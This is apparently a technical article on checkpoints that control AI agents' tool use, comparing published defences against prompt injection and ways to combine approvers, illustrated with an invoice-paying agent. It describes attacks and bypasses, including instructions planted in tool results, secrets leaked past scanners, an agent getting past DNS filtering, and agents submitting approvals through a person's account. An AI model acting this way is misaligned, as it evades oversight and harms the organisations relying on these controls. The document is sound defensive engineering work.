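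FORGE was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office tools and plants malicious instructions in what the tools return, an attack called *prompt injection*. An agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, ran the benchmark five times, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. With a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding FORGE, with rules about where each tool-call argument came from, reduced successful attacks to 0.9% and completed tasks to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which refuses consequential calls once untrusted material has reached the model, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks.

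The stricter policy would be useless for the invoice agent, which has to read an outside e-mail before every payment. Rules about individual arguments suit it better because they can let the amount come from the invoice and still require the account number to come from the company's records.

Agents did better with FORGE where its policy contained the rules of the job itself. In τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, agents have to follow an airline's and a shop's rules for bookings, refunds and similar matters. Palumbo and colleagues translated these rules into FORGE's policy language and also left them in the prompt. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, although one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse with FORGE. FORGE explains its refusals, so an agent can correct its mistake and try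 again. Payment rules are more like an airline's refund rules than like AgentDojo's varied errands, so the invoice company could reasonably hope for a smaller loss of performance than in AgentDojo, provided that it gets the rules right.

### In a gateway: AgentCore Policy

A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version. A company connects its tools to AgentCore Gateway and attaches a policy engine, which checks each request against the company's rules before the gateway gives access to a tool. The rules can refer to the user's identity and the tool's inputs. For example, the invoice company could permit payments below 5,000 euros when the agent acts for someone in the accounts department.

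Staff can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or in plain English for the service to translate. The service compares the translated rules with the tools' declared inputs and flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

A gateway keeps the rules outside the agent's code, so developers don't have to wrap each tool in each harness. A new agent on a different framework comes under the same policy as soon as it uses the gateway. AWS promises enforcement that stays reliable "regardless of how the agent is implemented", but this covers only actions that go through the gateway. If the agent's machine can reach the payment server directly, the agent can send payment requests that the gateway never checks. AWS's description includes no evaluation of how many attacks the product stops or how much useful work it prevents.

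A policy that considers only identity and inputs also can't take earlier actions into account. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) includes Cedar among the frameworks that judge each request in isolation. Such a policy can check whether an account number is on the company's register, but not whether the agent added it ten minutes earlier because of a request in an e-mail.

### On system calls: AgentBouncer

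Joos and Pradel built AgentBouncer for agents that write software. While a tool runs, the Linux kernel pauses each system call that concerns files, programs, the network or other processes and passes it to AgentBouncer, which either allows it or makes it fail with a permission error. Only the blocked call fails, so if a tool also tries to delete a system file, the deletion fails but the tool can still finish its advertised job.

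Even a simple command makes too many system calls for a language model to judge each one. In an average run without an attack, AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions. A list of 60 permitted patterns, such as reading the files any program needs to start, settled 96.69% of them. Reusing earlier answers from the same run settled nearly all the rest, and the language model judged about eight.

For those eight, the model receives the system call, the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for the tool call. It judges whether the system call is safe and whether the task needs it. It denies unsafe calls, and the less necessary a call seems, the more certain the model has to be that it is safe. AgentBouncer can do this only because the harness reports each tool call, so Joos and Pradel have to assume that the harness is sound.

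The test of AgentBouncer combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: an instruction in the task, a dishonest tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. Each of the 340 resulting attacks was placed in a real software task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of past bug reports with hidden tests. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. Without supervision, 99.41% of the attacks took effect, compared with 10.59% with AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of the tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without supervision, and AgentBouncer caused 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

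Two of the defences compared with AgentBouncer help explain this result. One classified each tool call as safe or unsafe beforehand. It let 11.47% of attacks through, nearly the same as AgentBouncer, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent solved only 1.18% of its tasks. The other monitored events on the machine and stopped the program after a harmful one. It let 33.82% of attacks through, and in 24 cases the full harm had already happened by the time it intervened. A check like this would come too late to be much use for a bank transfer.

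Most of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentBouncer were single steps that look harmless, such as reading a configuration file. Attacks that placed instructions in the user's task succeeded twice as often as the others (14.12% against 7.06%), which suggests that the context used to inform the model of the purpose also gives an attacker some influence over the model. Two of the 36 successes came from an earlier permission that was too broad, which is the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembering the results of earlier permission checks.

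AgentBouncer's model also doesn't receive what a program writes to a file. If the invoice agent added a line to the file that the old scheduled job pays from, the model would receive the file's name but not the amount or the account.

### At the edge of a virtual machine: Kairos

Hempel and colleagues put the check further out, at the edge of a small virtual machine. Under Kairos the agent runs inside this machine, which connects to the outside through a shared working folder, the network and the user's terminal. Tool calls, commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the edge as the same kinds of file operation and web request. If there are no other channels and the host machine is sound, no file change or web request takes effect outside until the checkpoint releases it. Hempel and colleagues guarantee only this *confinement*, which they distinguish from *authorisation*, the choice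 of what to release.

The operator writes an authorisation policy that names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the parties who may receive it. Kairos refuses any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a message's recipient, match values from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to that destination. It *defers* everything else.

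A deferred change to a file goes into a temporary copy that only the agent can use. The network proxy holds a deferred request, and the agent carries on with a placeholder answer. A monitor or a person then decides whether to allow the action before anything becomes irreversible, using the agent's later steps as additional evidence. Suppose a setup guide from the internet tells a coding agent to install a small script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Whether the script is ordinary or malicious becomes clear only when it runs.

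Some requests can't wait like this because the agent needs the real answer before it can continue. A payment can usually wait, since the invoice agent can read the next invoice without the bank's reply.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the success rate of 629 attacks on a GPT-4.1-based agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent has to work out its steps as it goes, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with a published 37.8% without a defence. The agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before, but under attack it completed only 37.1% of its users' tasks, down from 55.5%, because later steps often depended on something that Kairos was holding. On a third benchmark, where the attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, down from 52.4%.

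The benchmarks simulate their tools, so none of these tests took place at the edge of a virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues instead wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos to evaluate. This gave the policy tool names and arguments, which it wouldn't have in real use. The results are good evidence for deferral and for the rules about sources, but they don't show how well Kairos would handle bare file operations and web requests. AgentBouncer's results are stronger in this respect because its attacks ran as real programs. FORGE's figures on AgentDojo aren't directly comparable with those of Kairos, since the models and attacks were different.

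### Keeping track of data: Tether

A single system call doesn't reveal that a file's contents have changed. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks confidential data. A checkpoint can distinguish them if it keeps a record of what each file contains, which makes its policy *stateful*.

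Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and traces its system calls. From these it infers simpler actions such as reading, copying and uploading, and compares them with the policy. It makes the changes permanent if the policy permits every action and discards them otherwise. Each file has a label for how confidential it is and another for how trustworthy. When a program copies a file *s* to a destination *d*, the new label of *d* is

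σ′(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

where σ(s) is the label of *s*, loc(d) is the label of the folder that contains *d*, and ⊔ picks the more restrictive of two labels. The report in the example becomes confidential at the moment of the copy. One rule against uploading confidential files then covers any number of intermediate copies.

System calls don't show which data a program used, so if a program reads a secret file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as secret too. A search through every file on the machine can therefore count as reading all its secrets, and such reads caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in the evaluation.

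Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 4.7% of 1,590 ordinary runs. Auto Mode, a check in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the ordinary runs. When it also received Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the ordinary runs.

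The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, so it excludes work done by background processes and in databases. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data movement, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a person or program to examine the content. They also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

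Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of the policy in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, including that secret data is never sent to an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether correctly infers actions from system calls. To check that assumption, they generated many test programs and had an agent try to defeat the system. They found errors both ways and corrected them.

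At the invoice company, Tether could mark incoming e-mail as untrusted and the scheduled job's payment file as trusted. A rule against copying untrusted data into trusted files would then keep an account number in an e-mail out of the payment file, even if the number passed through several other files first. The rule would not prevent a change of bank details inside the accounting system, because that change happens in a database.

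### At the exit and at the service

A check at the network exit is simpler to build than one on system calls, and for many agents it covers most of the actions that matter, since e-mails and payments both have to leave the machine. Most traffic is encrypted, so the exit needs a proxy that decrypts each request, examines it and encrypts it again. Kairos and AgentBouncer both include such a proxy. The proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so it needs as much protection as the decision point.

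The service that owns a resource is the last place where a request can be refused. A check there covers the agent, the agent's scripts, a forgotten program on another machine and a person at a keyboard. In the Amazon Quick case, the check was in the interface, and the servers answered any request that bypassed it. However, the service receives only the finished request. A request to pay 4,000 euros to a certain account doesn't show that the account number came from an e-mail. The service must also be able to recognise the agent. If the agent uses an accountant's login, it gets all the accountant's permissions.

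### Closing the routes that remain

Every place in the table leaves some routes uncovered. The most effective remedy is often to remove what a route depends on, which for a payment is usually the credential. If only the payment server holds the bank credential, a script on the agent's machine can reach the bank but can't pay. FORGE can add a credential to a web request on the server's side, so the agent never handles it. Kairos leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine, which seems acceptable only if every request that uses them has to pass through the proxy. After moving a credential, the company should also cancel the old one, because copies may survive in logs and backups. The program that holds the credential must require a permit, because otherwise it will carry out payment requests from anyone.

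The agent's machine should have only one way out to the network. AgentBouncer allows connections only to the machine itself and to the proxy. Kairos uses a firewall rule that sends all outgoing traffic to its proxy. The rule has to cover minor services such as the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into addresses. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past its DNS filtering and reached an outside chatbot.

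Exceptions need the same attention. An agent that uses a hosted model must constantly send it text. Kairos records this traffic but lets it through, on the assumption that the model's provider isn't working with the attacker.

Many tools, like the component in Zeph, have an outer function that requests a verdict and an inner one that carries out the action. Other programs must not be able to call the inner function. The company can run it as a separate process that accepts connections only from the checkpoint and requires a permit with every request. The receiving program must also verify the caller's identity itself. FORGE's policy engine does this by checking a certificate, login token or key, and it rejects any request whose sender it can't verify.

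### Refusing unknown actions

A checkpoint can refuse any action its policy doesn't recognise. This closes routes nobody has thought of, but it also stops agents from completing much of their general work. Joos and Pradel ran AgentBouncer without its language model, so that it refused everything outside the list of 60 patterns. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks, mainly because it couldn't write to the code it was supposed to repair. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, attack success hardly changed, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%.

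These agents' work varied, and nobody could list in advance what it would require. Joos and Pradel think a fixed list may be enough when tasks follow a known pattern. Paying invoices follows one. The agent reads mail, compares an invoice with an order, sorts files and requests a payment. The company can list what these steps need, refuse everything else, and add to the list when a legitimate invoice gets stuck.

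### Passing restrictions to sub-agents

On Linux, a program inherits the restrictions of the program that started it, so a check on system calls also covers scripts and whatever those scripts start. A virtual machine likewise confines everything inside it. But a sub-agent on another machine or at an outside provider inherits no restrictions unless someone sets them up, so it needs its own narrow credential and the same controlled outbound route.

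Approvals should not pass down in the same way. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system of cooperating agents that looks for evidence that a type of drug affects a given health outcome. Their policy required a supervisor's approval before an agent could read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and each delegation to a sub-agent started a new session that needed fresh approval. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised requests succeeded. It blocked 40 attempts, and after a refusal the sub-agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were still correct.

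### From developer discipline to the kernel

A company may have all these measures on paper and still depend on developers remembering to route each tool through the checkpoint. *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026) ranks the ways of forcing tools through a checkpoint by who or what does the forcing. At the lowest level, developers wrap each tool by convention, which covers only the tools they remember to wrap.

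The next level adds a *linter*, a program that examines source code without running it. It reports places where the code directly calls a function that has effects instead of going through the wrapper. It can't follow a call if the program chooses the function while running, and it can't examine what happens inside other people's libraries. It therefore catches mainly honest mistakes in the company's own code.

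Higher up, the kernel can force tools to go through the checkpoint. One method puts the tools in a *network namespace*, a private network that the kernel creates for a group of programs. The tools can reach only the checkpoint on this network, so any other connection fails. *Stop Means Stop* reports tests of this method with five Python frameworks. In each, an unwrapped tool failed to connect to the outside, and the wrapped tools worked as before. The tests used scripted plans instead of live models, so they didn't have to allow connections to a model provider.

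The other method uses *eBPF*, which runs small programs inside the kernel. These programs check every attempt to connect or send data and allow only those addressed to the checkpoint. This method doesn't require a separate network, and *Stop Means Stop* recommends it where the kernel supports it.

Both methods cover network traffic from the confined programs but miss effects that need no network. A tool can write to a shared folder, or communicate with another program on the same machine through messages or shared memory. The invoice company's scheduled job is one such gap, because the agent only has to write to a file.

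The top rung restricts these channels with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock, which can limit a program's writing to particular folders. In a small test, an unwrapped tool tried to use a file, a local connection and shared memory. The restrictions blocked all three, which had worked without them. Landlock still let a tool write in its own working folder.

Any channel the company leaves out of these profiles again depends on developers. The whole ladder also depends on an honest approver and a kernel without exploitable flaws, and it applies only to the programs the company has confined.

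### The invoice agent's checkpoint

The invoice company has a narrow task and one action that would be very expensive to get wrong. Its main enforcement point should be in the payment server, the last component it controls before the bank. The server would hold the only credential that the bank accepts from software.

The payment server has no information about why the agent is making a payment, so the company also needs a hook in the harness that sends the decision point the invoice, the agent's recent steps and the source of the account number. The hook doesn't have to block anything. An attacker may have influenced some of this information, so the decision point should take the amount and the account from the payment itself and treat what the hook sends as evidence.

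Moving the credential stops the agent from bypassing the checkpoint with a command that contacts the bank, once the company has cancelled the old credential from the trial. As a second barrier, the agent's machine should be able to reach only the mail server, the accounting system, the payment server and the model's provider.

The company should remove the agent's permission to write to the scheduled job's file. Landlock can enforce this if the file's folder is on the agent's machine. The company should also make the job send payments to the payment server instead of the bank. This second change matters more because it will still work if somebody gives another program access to the file.

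The check on changes to bank details belongs in the accounting system. If the company put it in the records tool, a spreadsheet import could still change an account number without approval. The accounting system can require the same authorisation for imports and for changes made through the records tool, and the finance officer will have to approve a supplier's new account before anyone can pay into it.

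None of this requires a language model to judge system calls. AgentBouncer's approach would become worth using if the company also asked the agent to write software, because a fixed list would then block too many legitimate calls.

The agent has to e-mail suppliers, so the exit must let messages through to the mail server, but a message with confidential prices looks much like any other at the exit. The check on outgoing mail should therefore use the recipient and text from the mail tool, along with the harness's record of which files the agent has read. The mail server should accept the agent's messages only from that tool.

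## Combining several approvers into one verdict

The invoice company's rule engine, monitor and finance officer will sometimes give different verdicts on a payment, and sometimes one of them will give none. The company needs a fixed rule for combining the verdicts it receives into one, and a poor rule can produce bad decisions even when the approvers are good.

### The possible verdicts

A checkpoint needs at least two verdicts, allow and deny. Most designs add a third, which sends the action to a person. A checkpoint can also alter the action, for example by removing confidential prices from an e-mail, and let the altered version run. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification for controls on agents, provides for allow, warn, deny and escalate, and can also redact text. A warning doesn't stop the action, so it is useful only if somebody reads it.

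The answers "allow", "ask a person" and "deny" run from least to most restrictive, so the decision point can take the most restrictive answer it receives. If the rule engine denies a payment and the monitor asks for a review, the decision point denies the payment without asking the finance officer. If the rule engine allows it and the monitor asks for a review, the officer decides. An answer that alters the action can't be ranked this way because it produces a different action.

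### XACML's combining rules

The XACML standard from OASIS defines several rules for combining the results of policies. These combining rules also work for approvers if each approver's answer counts as the result of one policy. The table applies six combining rules to the rule engine and the monitor. "Indeterminate" means that an error prevented an answer, and "not applicable" means that no policy rule covered the request.

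| Combining rule | Engine permits, monitor denies | Engine permits, monitor crashes | Neither has a rule for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides (any denial wins) | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides (any permission wins) | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable, engine first | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
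| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

The names of the last two are misleading. Deny-unless-permit releases a payment if even one approver permits it, whatever the others answer, so it is less strict than it sounds. Permit-unless-deny blocks the payment if any approver denies it, but releases it if all the approvers crash. OASIS suggests both for the top level of a policy because they always return a definite answer.

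In a safe two-level arrangement, the decision point combines the approvers' verdicts with deny-overrides, then passes the single result through deny-unless-permit. Because deny-unless-permit receives only one input, it can't let one approver overrule another. It only turns "indeterminate" and "not applicable" into a denial.

Deny-overrides also considers which decisions a failed policy could have returned. If the policy could only have permitted the action, its failure can't have hidden a denial, so another policy's permission still stands. If it could have denied the action, the result is indeterminate.

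"Not applicable" is more dangerous, because deny-overrides ignores it whenever another policy returns a verdict. If a configuration mistake makes the monitor return "not applicable" for every payment, the engine's permission alone is enough to approve each one, with no visible sign of a fault. The decision point therefore needs a list of the approvers that must return a verdict for each kind of action, and it should treat "not applicable" from any of them as a denial.

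Under first-applicable, the verdict depends entirely on the order of the rules. Suppose one rule permits payments to known suppliers and the next denies payments above 5,000 euros. A payment of 50,000 euros to a known supplier matches the first rule, so the decision point approves it without checking the limit. Only-one-applicable returns an error when two policies cover the same request. This helps find accidental overlaps, but it doesn't work for approvers that must all judge the same payment.

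A *threshold* rule allows an action if at least *k* of *n* approvers permit it. None of OASIS's combining algorithms counts votes, so a company that wants a threshold has to add its own. Thresholds suit approvers that make the same kind of estimate, such as three monitors, but are a poor fit for written rules. Two monitors that permit an action could outvote a rule that rejects it because the supplier isn't on the approved list.

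### Why one permission should not be enough

If one approval is enough to allow an action, an agent only has to satisfy the most lenient approver, so each approver becomes a way around the others. The payment still passes through the checkpoint and receives a genuine verdict, which makes the problem harder to find than a route that skips the checkpoint. Adding an approver also weakens the checkpoint. If the company adds a monitor to check whether invoices look genuine, a convincing invoice can get a payment approved even if it exceeds the rule engine's limit.

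People usually choose this rule because they need exceptions. For example, the finance officer may have to pay a new supplier before anyone has updated the register. It is safer to write the exception into the condition it concerns, so that the supplier must either be on the register or have the finance officer's approval. That approval then replaces only the register check, and the amount limit and the monitor's check still apply.

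### The Agentic Reference Monitor

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a checkpoint, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), in which no layer can overrule another's denial. ARM is a proxy between the agent and its MCP tool servers. It checks every tool call against four layers in a fixed order, and each layer returns "pass" or "deny". The first denial ends the evaluation, and the call goes ahead only if all four layers pass it.

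The first layer enforces limits that don't depend on the task. For example, it denies arguments longer than 10,000 characters, arguments that look like passwords or access keys, and more than 100 calls to the same tool in a session. The third layer derives limits from each tool's declared inputs, such as a maximum of 100 characters for a free-text field called "note" or "comment". The fourth applies the operator's rules about tools, budgets and values.

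The second layer considers where the data in the call came from. ARM keeps a graph of tool calls and results and gives every piece of data one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, these are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's input and the system's instructions. A call *v* gets the lowest level found among the data that led to it:

MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), taken over all data u from which v descends

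Here τ(*u*) is the trust level of *u*. By default, ARM denies a call whose level is below "trusted tool output". If whole e-mails were labelled, this rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anything, because every amount comes from a supplier's message. ARM can also label individual fields, so the company could accept the amount from an invoice but not the account number. Somebody has to assign those labels, and Chinaei regards it as an open problem how to safely raise a value's trust level after a check.

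The second layer also treats a refusal as information, since a refusal can reveal, for instance, that a protected file exists. ARM links each refusal to the next tool call and denies that call too. Chinaei acknowledges that this may block harmless work. Taken literally, the published algorithm also seems to deny a third call, because the second denial is itself a refusal. Under ARM's rule, an agent can't correct a refused call and try again, which FORGE allows.

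ARM's decisions involve no language model, because a model exposed to the same content as the agent could fall for the same attack. Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attack scenarios. ARM blocked all three, a simpler version without the graph blocked none, and a decision took less than a millisecond. This supports using the graph. But the test didn't measure how often ARM blocks legitimate calls or how it performs with live models, so it doesn't show that the invoice company could operate with ARM in place.

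### The Agent Control Specification

ACS adds the results of classifiers and model judges to the request as *annotations* instead of counting them as votes. One policy reads these along with everything else and returns the verdict. The combining rule is then part of the policy, where an auditor can read it, and it can be more specific than a general rule. For example, the policy could deny any payment to an unlisted supplier, and send a payment to the finance officer if the monitor's score is above 0.3 and the account number is less than a month old.

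Microsoft specifies eight points at which the harness can request a verdict: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each model call and each tool call. At each point, ACS puts the request into a standard form containing the action under review, the annotations, details of the tool and a snapshot of the session. It then runs the policy and converts the result into a standard verdict, which the harness applies. Only the check before a tool call can stop a payment, because the check afterward can do no more than withhold the result from the model.

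ACS retains nothing between requests. If the policy depends on which files the agent has read or whether somebody has already approved the payment, the harness must include that information in the snapshot. One policy can therefore serve harnesses written in different languages, and in Microsoft's example it denies an external e-mail in both Python and Node. But the verdict depends on the snapshot being accurate and complete. If a harness omits a confidential file from the session's history, ACS can allow an e-mail that the policy would otherwise have denied.

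ARM's rule is easier to verify because adding a layer can never allow something that ARM would have denied before. ACS doesn't guarantee this, since a policy author can write a rule that lets a reassuring annotation cancel a denial. The invoice company could use ACS for its flexibility and still require its policy authors to follow ARM's restriction, so that annotations can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient.

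### Order, early stopping and missing answers

If a single denial is enough to block an action, the decision point can stop at the first one, because no later answer could change the result. It therefore makes sense to apply fast rules first, then a slow monitor, and to ask a person last. But stopping early loses information. OASIS points out that the obligations attached to a verdict can vary with the order in which the decision point evaluates the policies. If the company wants an alert whenever the monitor detects possible fraud, it won't get one for payments that the engine has already denied. The company also can't measure the monitor's errors unless the monitor sometimes evaluates payments that the engine has denied.

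When a system stops at the first permission, one approver's permission is enough to allow the action. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a guard called SafeAgents that scans each tool call with a set of fixed checks. Serious findings block the call, and lesser ones go to a language model that acts as judge. A call with no findings never reaches the judge. In two runs, the agent sent out a secret in a form that the scanner didn't flag, so the judge never reviewed the call. Checking in this order saves money, but the judge can correct the scanner only when it reports a lesser finding, not when it misses a problem.

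The judge also failed to return a readable verdict on most of the 18 calls that reached it. It returned a verdict to block 6 of them, but the guard couldn't read its output for the other 12, so the guard failed closed and blocked those too. Singh and Srinivasa later replayed the calls and found that the judge had been running out of space for its answer. When they raised its limit from 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) to 2,048, it returned a readable verdict to block all 18. A log that recorded only blocked calls would have hidden the judge's failures. The decision point should record an error as an error even when it leads to a denial.

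Other software handles errors in the opposite way. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents repeatedly improve a program and a separate evaluator scores each version. Before each tool call, a program called a *broker* runs a series of handlers, some of which stop agents from reading the evaluator's source code. If a handler crashes, the broker logs the error, skips that handler and runs the rest, so that one faulty handler can't disable the others. If the broker times out, no handler runs.

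In EvoTrias, a denial from any permission rule overrides the other rules, but a rule that has crashed can't issue one. A call that no rule has claimed goes to the coding agent's ordinary permission system, which may well allow it. Skipping a failed handler is reasonable for the broker's other job, tracking tasks, where mistakes can usually be fixed. At the invoice company, skipping a failed handler would release payments on the engine's permission alone whenever the monitor was down. A broker can do both jobs if each handler is labeled "required" or "optional" and the failure of a required handler counts as a denial.

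### Altered actions

Suppose the invoice agent requests a payment of 6,000 euros, and the rule engine reduces it to the 5,000-euro limit. The monitor has already confirmed that 6,000 euros matches the invoice. No approver has judged a payment of 5,000 euros, and the supplier will probably complain. After any alteration, the decision point has to discard the earlier judgements and send the new version to every required approver.

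Two approvers may also propose conflicting changes. One might delete a paragraph of prices from an e-mail to a supplier while the other adds a reference number to the same paragraph. Merging the two edits would create a message that neither approver has judged. The decision point can avoid this by applying one change at a time and restarting the checks after each. If approvers can only remove text, the process must end, because the message keeps getting shorter. If they can also add text, they may undo each other's changes indefinitely, so the decision point needs to limit the number of rounds and deny the action when the limit is reached.

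EvoTrias passes each handler's result to the next in order of priority. If a handler alters the action, only later handlers receive the altered version, so handlers that alter actions should run before handlers that judge them. Ai and colleagues also found that OpenCode, one of the coding agents they used, reports a call's original arguments after the call has run, even if a hook has changed them. A log built from those reports would then record the original action instead of the one that ran.

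For payments, the company should probably forbid alterations. The checkpoint can deny the payment and explain the limit, and the agent can submit a new request.

### Whether monitors should be able to block

AWS's design guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that deterministic logic, such as a policy engine, decide how risky an action is and therefore whether a person must approve it. A language model can also classify the risk, but a deterministic layer should check its classification. AWS's reason is that a model exposed to untrusted content can be manipulated into rating a dangerous request as low-risk.

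This is a good reason never to let a monitor grant permission or remove the need for a review, but a much weaker reason to stop it from blocking. If a single denial is enough to block an action, an attacker who completely controls the monitor's answers can make it permit everything, but the company is then no worse off than with the rule engine alone. The attacker could also make it deny everything, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't move any money. But a purely advisory monitor can't stop a payment that breaks no written rule, which is the kind the company bought it to catch.

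The main argument against letting monitors block actions is that false alarms would stop legitimate ones. One compromise is to make the engine's denials final but have a monitor's denial hold the payment until the finance officer has reviewed it. AWS warns that sending every action to people leads them to approve without thinking. It recommends reserving human review for consequential actions and showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. AWS also accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each one can be revoked and covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource.

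### What the rules do to error rates

Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 payments, 10 of them harmful. The rule engine catches 70% of harmful payments and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The monitor catches 80% and wrongly blocks 4%. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that the two err independently.

| Arrangement | Harmful payments missed, of 10 | Harmless payments blocked, of 990 |
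|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 3 | 9.9 |
| Monitor alone | 2 | 39.6 |
| Any denial wins | 0.6 | 49.1 |
| Any permission wins | 4.4 | 0.4 |

If one denial is enough to block a payment, a harmful payment gets through only if both approvers miss it, so the expected number missed is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A harmless payment gets through only if both approve it, so the expected number wrongly blocked is 990 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.96), or about 49. If one approval is enough to allow a payment, the checkpoint stops a harmful payment only if both approvers catch it, so the expected number missed is 10 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 4.4, more than either approver would miss alone.

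Under the compromise, the monitor holds about 42 payments for the finance officer, of which only 2.4 are harmful. If the officer always decides correctly, the checkpoint still misses 0.6 harmful payments, but it wrongly blocks 9.9 harmless ones instead of 49. If the officer approves half of the held harmful payments out of habit, the checkpoint misses 1.8.

A threshold can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the company uses three monitors, each as good as the one above, and allows a payment if at least two of them permit it. If their errors are independent, they would miss about 1 harmful payment and wrongly block about 5 harmless ones, compared with 2 and 40 for a single monitor. But three copies of the same model with the same prompt would tend to make the same mistakes, so the company would gain very little.

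Independence matters for the rule engine and the monitor too. If the 2 harmful payments the monitor misses are among the 3 the engine misses, "any denial wins" misses 2, instead of the 0.6 expected if their errors were independent. The engine then catches nothing that the monitor misses. Errors are likely to overlap like this when the approvers rely on the same information, for example if both trust a supplier register that the agent can edit.

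These figures assume that every payment reaches the checkpoint. If 5% of the 10 harmful payments take an alternative route, 0.5 get through unjudged, and the approvers miss 6% of the other 9.5. The total number of harmful payments that get through is then 0.5 + 0.57 = 1.07 instead of 0.6, and even perfect approvers couldn't reduce it below 0.5.

### Approving a destination and approving what goes there

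Approvers can also agree on an action when none of them has judged the part that matters. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload status reports to an approved service. A guard checked the destination of each request. The agent's programs ran in a sandbox with no network connection, so a *mediator* outside the sandbox sent the requests the guard approved. In some runs, a malicious instruction in the agent's files told it to include a secret in what it sent to that service.

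Their larger experiment had 300 runs, with these results:

| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets in the content | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator restored the uploads by letting the guard's permission override the sandbox's refusal. This meant that one approver's permission was enough for a network request, and the guard had approved only the destination. The check for secrets helped, but it missed a secret in a form it didn't recognise.

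Singh and Srinivasa then tried a mediator that would deliver only a fixed public message to one address. It blocked both attacks but also rejected both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After they made the mediator treat the notations as equivalent, it allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks. This illustrates why a checkpoint needs a canonical form. All these experiments were small and used one model on tasks the researchers had written themselves, so the rates may not carry over to other systems, but the distinction between destination and content doesn't depend on the rates.

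For the invoice company, approving the bank as a destination doesn't approve the account that receives the money, and approving a supplier's address doesn't approve an attachment with another supplier's prices. The company could list the parts of each action that can cause harm, such as the recipient, amount, account and attachments, and name at least one approver for each, so that a part with no approver is easy to find.

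### Proving that a person approved

Even the strictest rule for combining approvals fails if the agent can submit a person's approval itself. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a financial technology startup, Bashi AI, where the only approval for 71 of 263 changes to the product's code was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The figure comes from *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead's own study of the company.

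The company kept its code on GitHub, where a rule required someone other than the author to approve each change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main version (not counting those made by a program that updates software libraries) met the rule, and GitHub showed 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by Manji. He compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions and found that an agent had submitted all 86 approvals his account had given to other people's changes since late September.

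Manji made some of the decisions about the 71 changes himself and had an agent relay them. He left others to agents instructed to review the work critically. He kept no record of who made each decision, so nobody can now tell how many of the changes a person approved.

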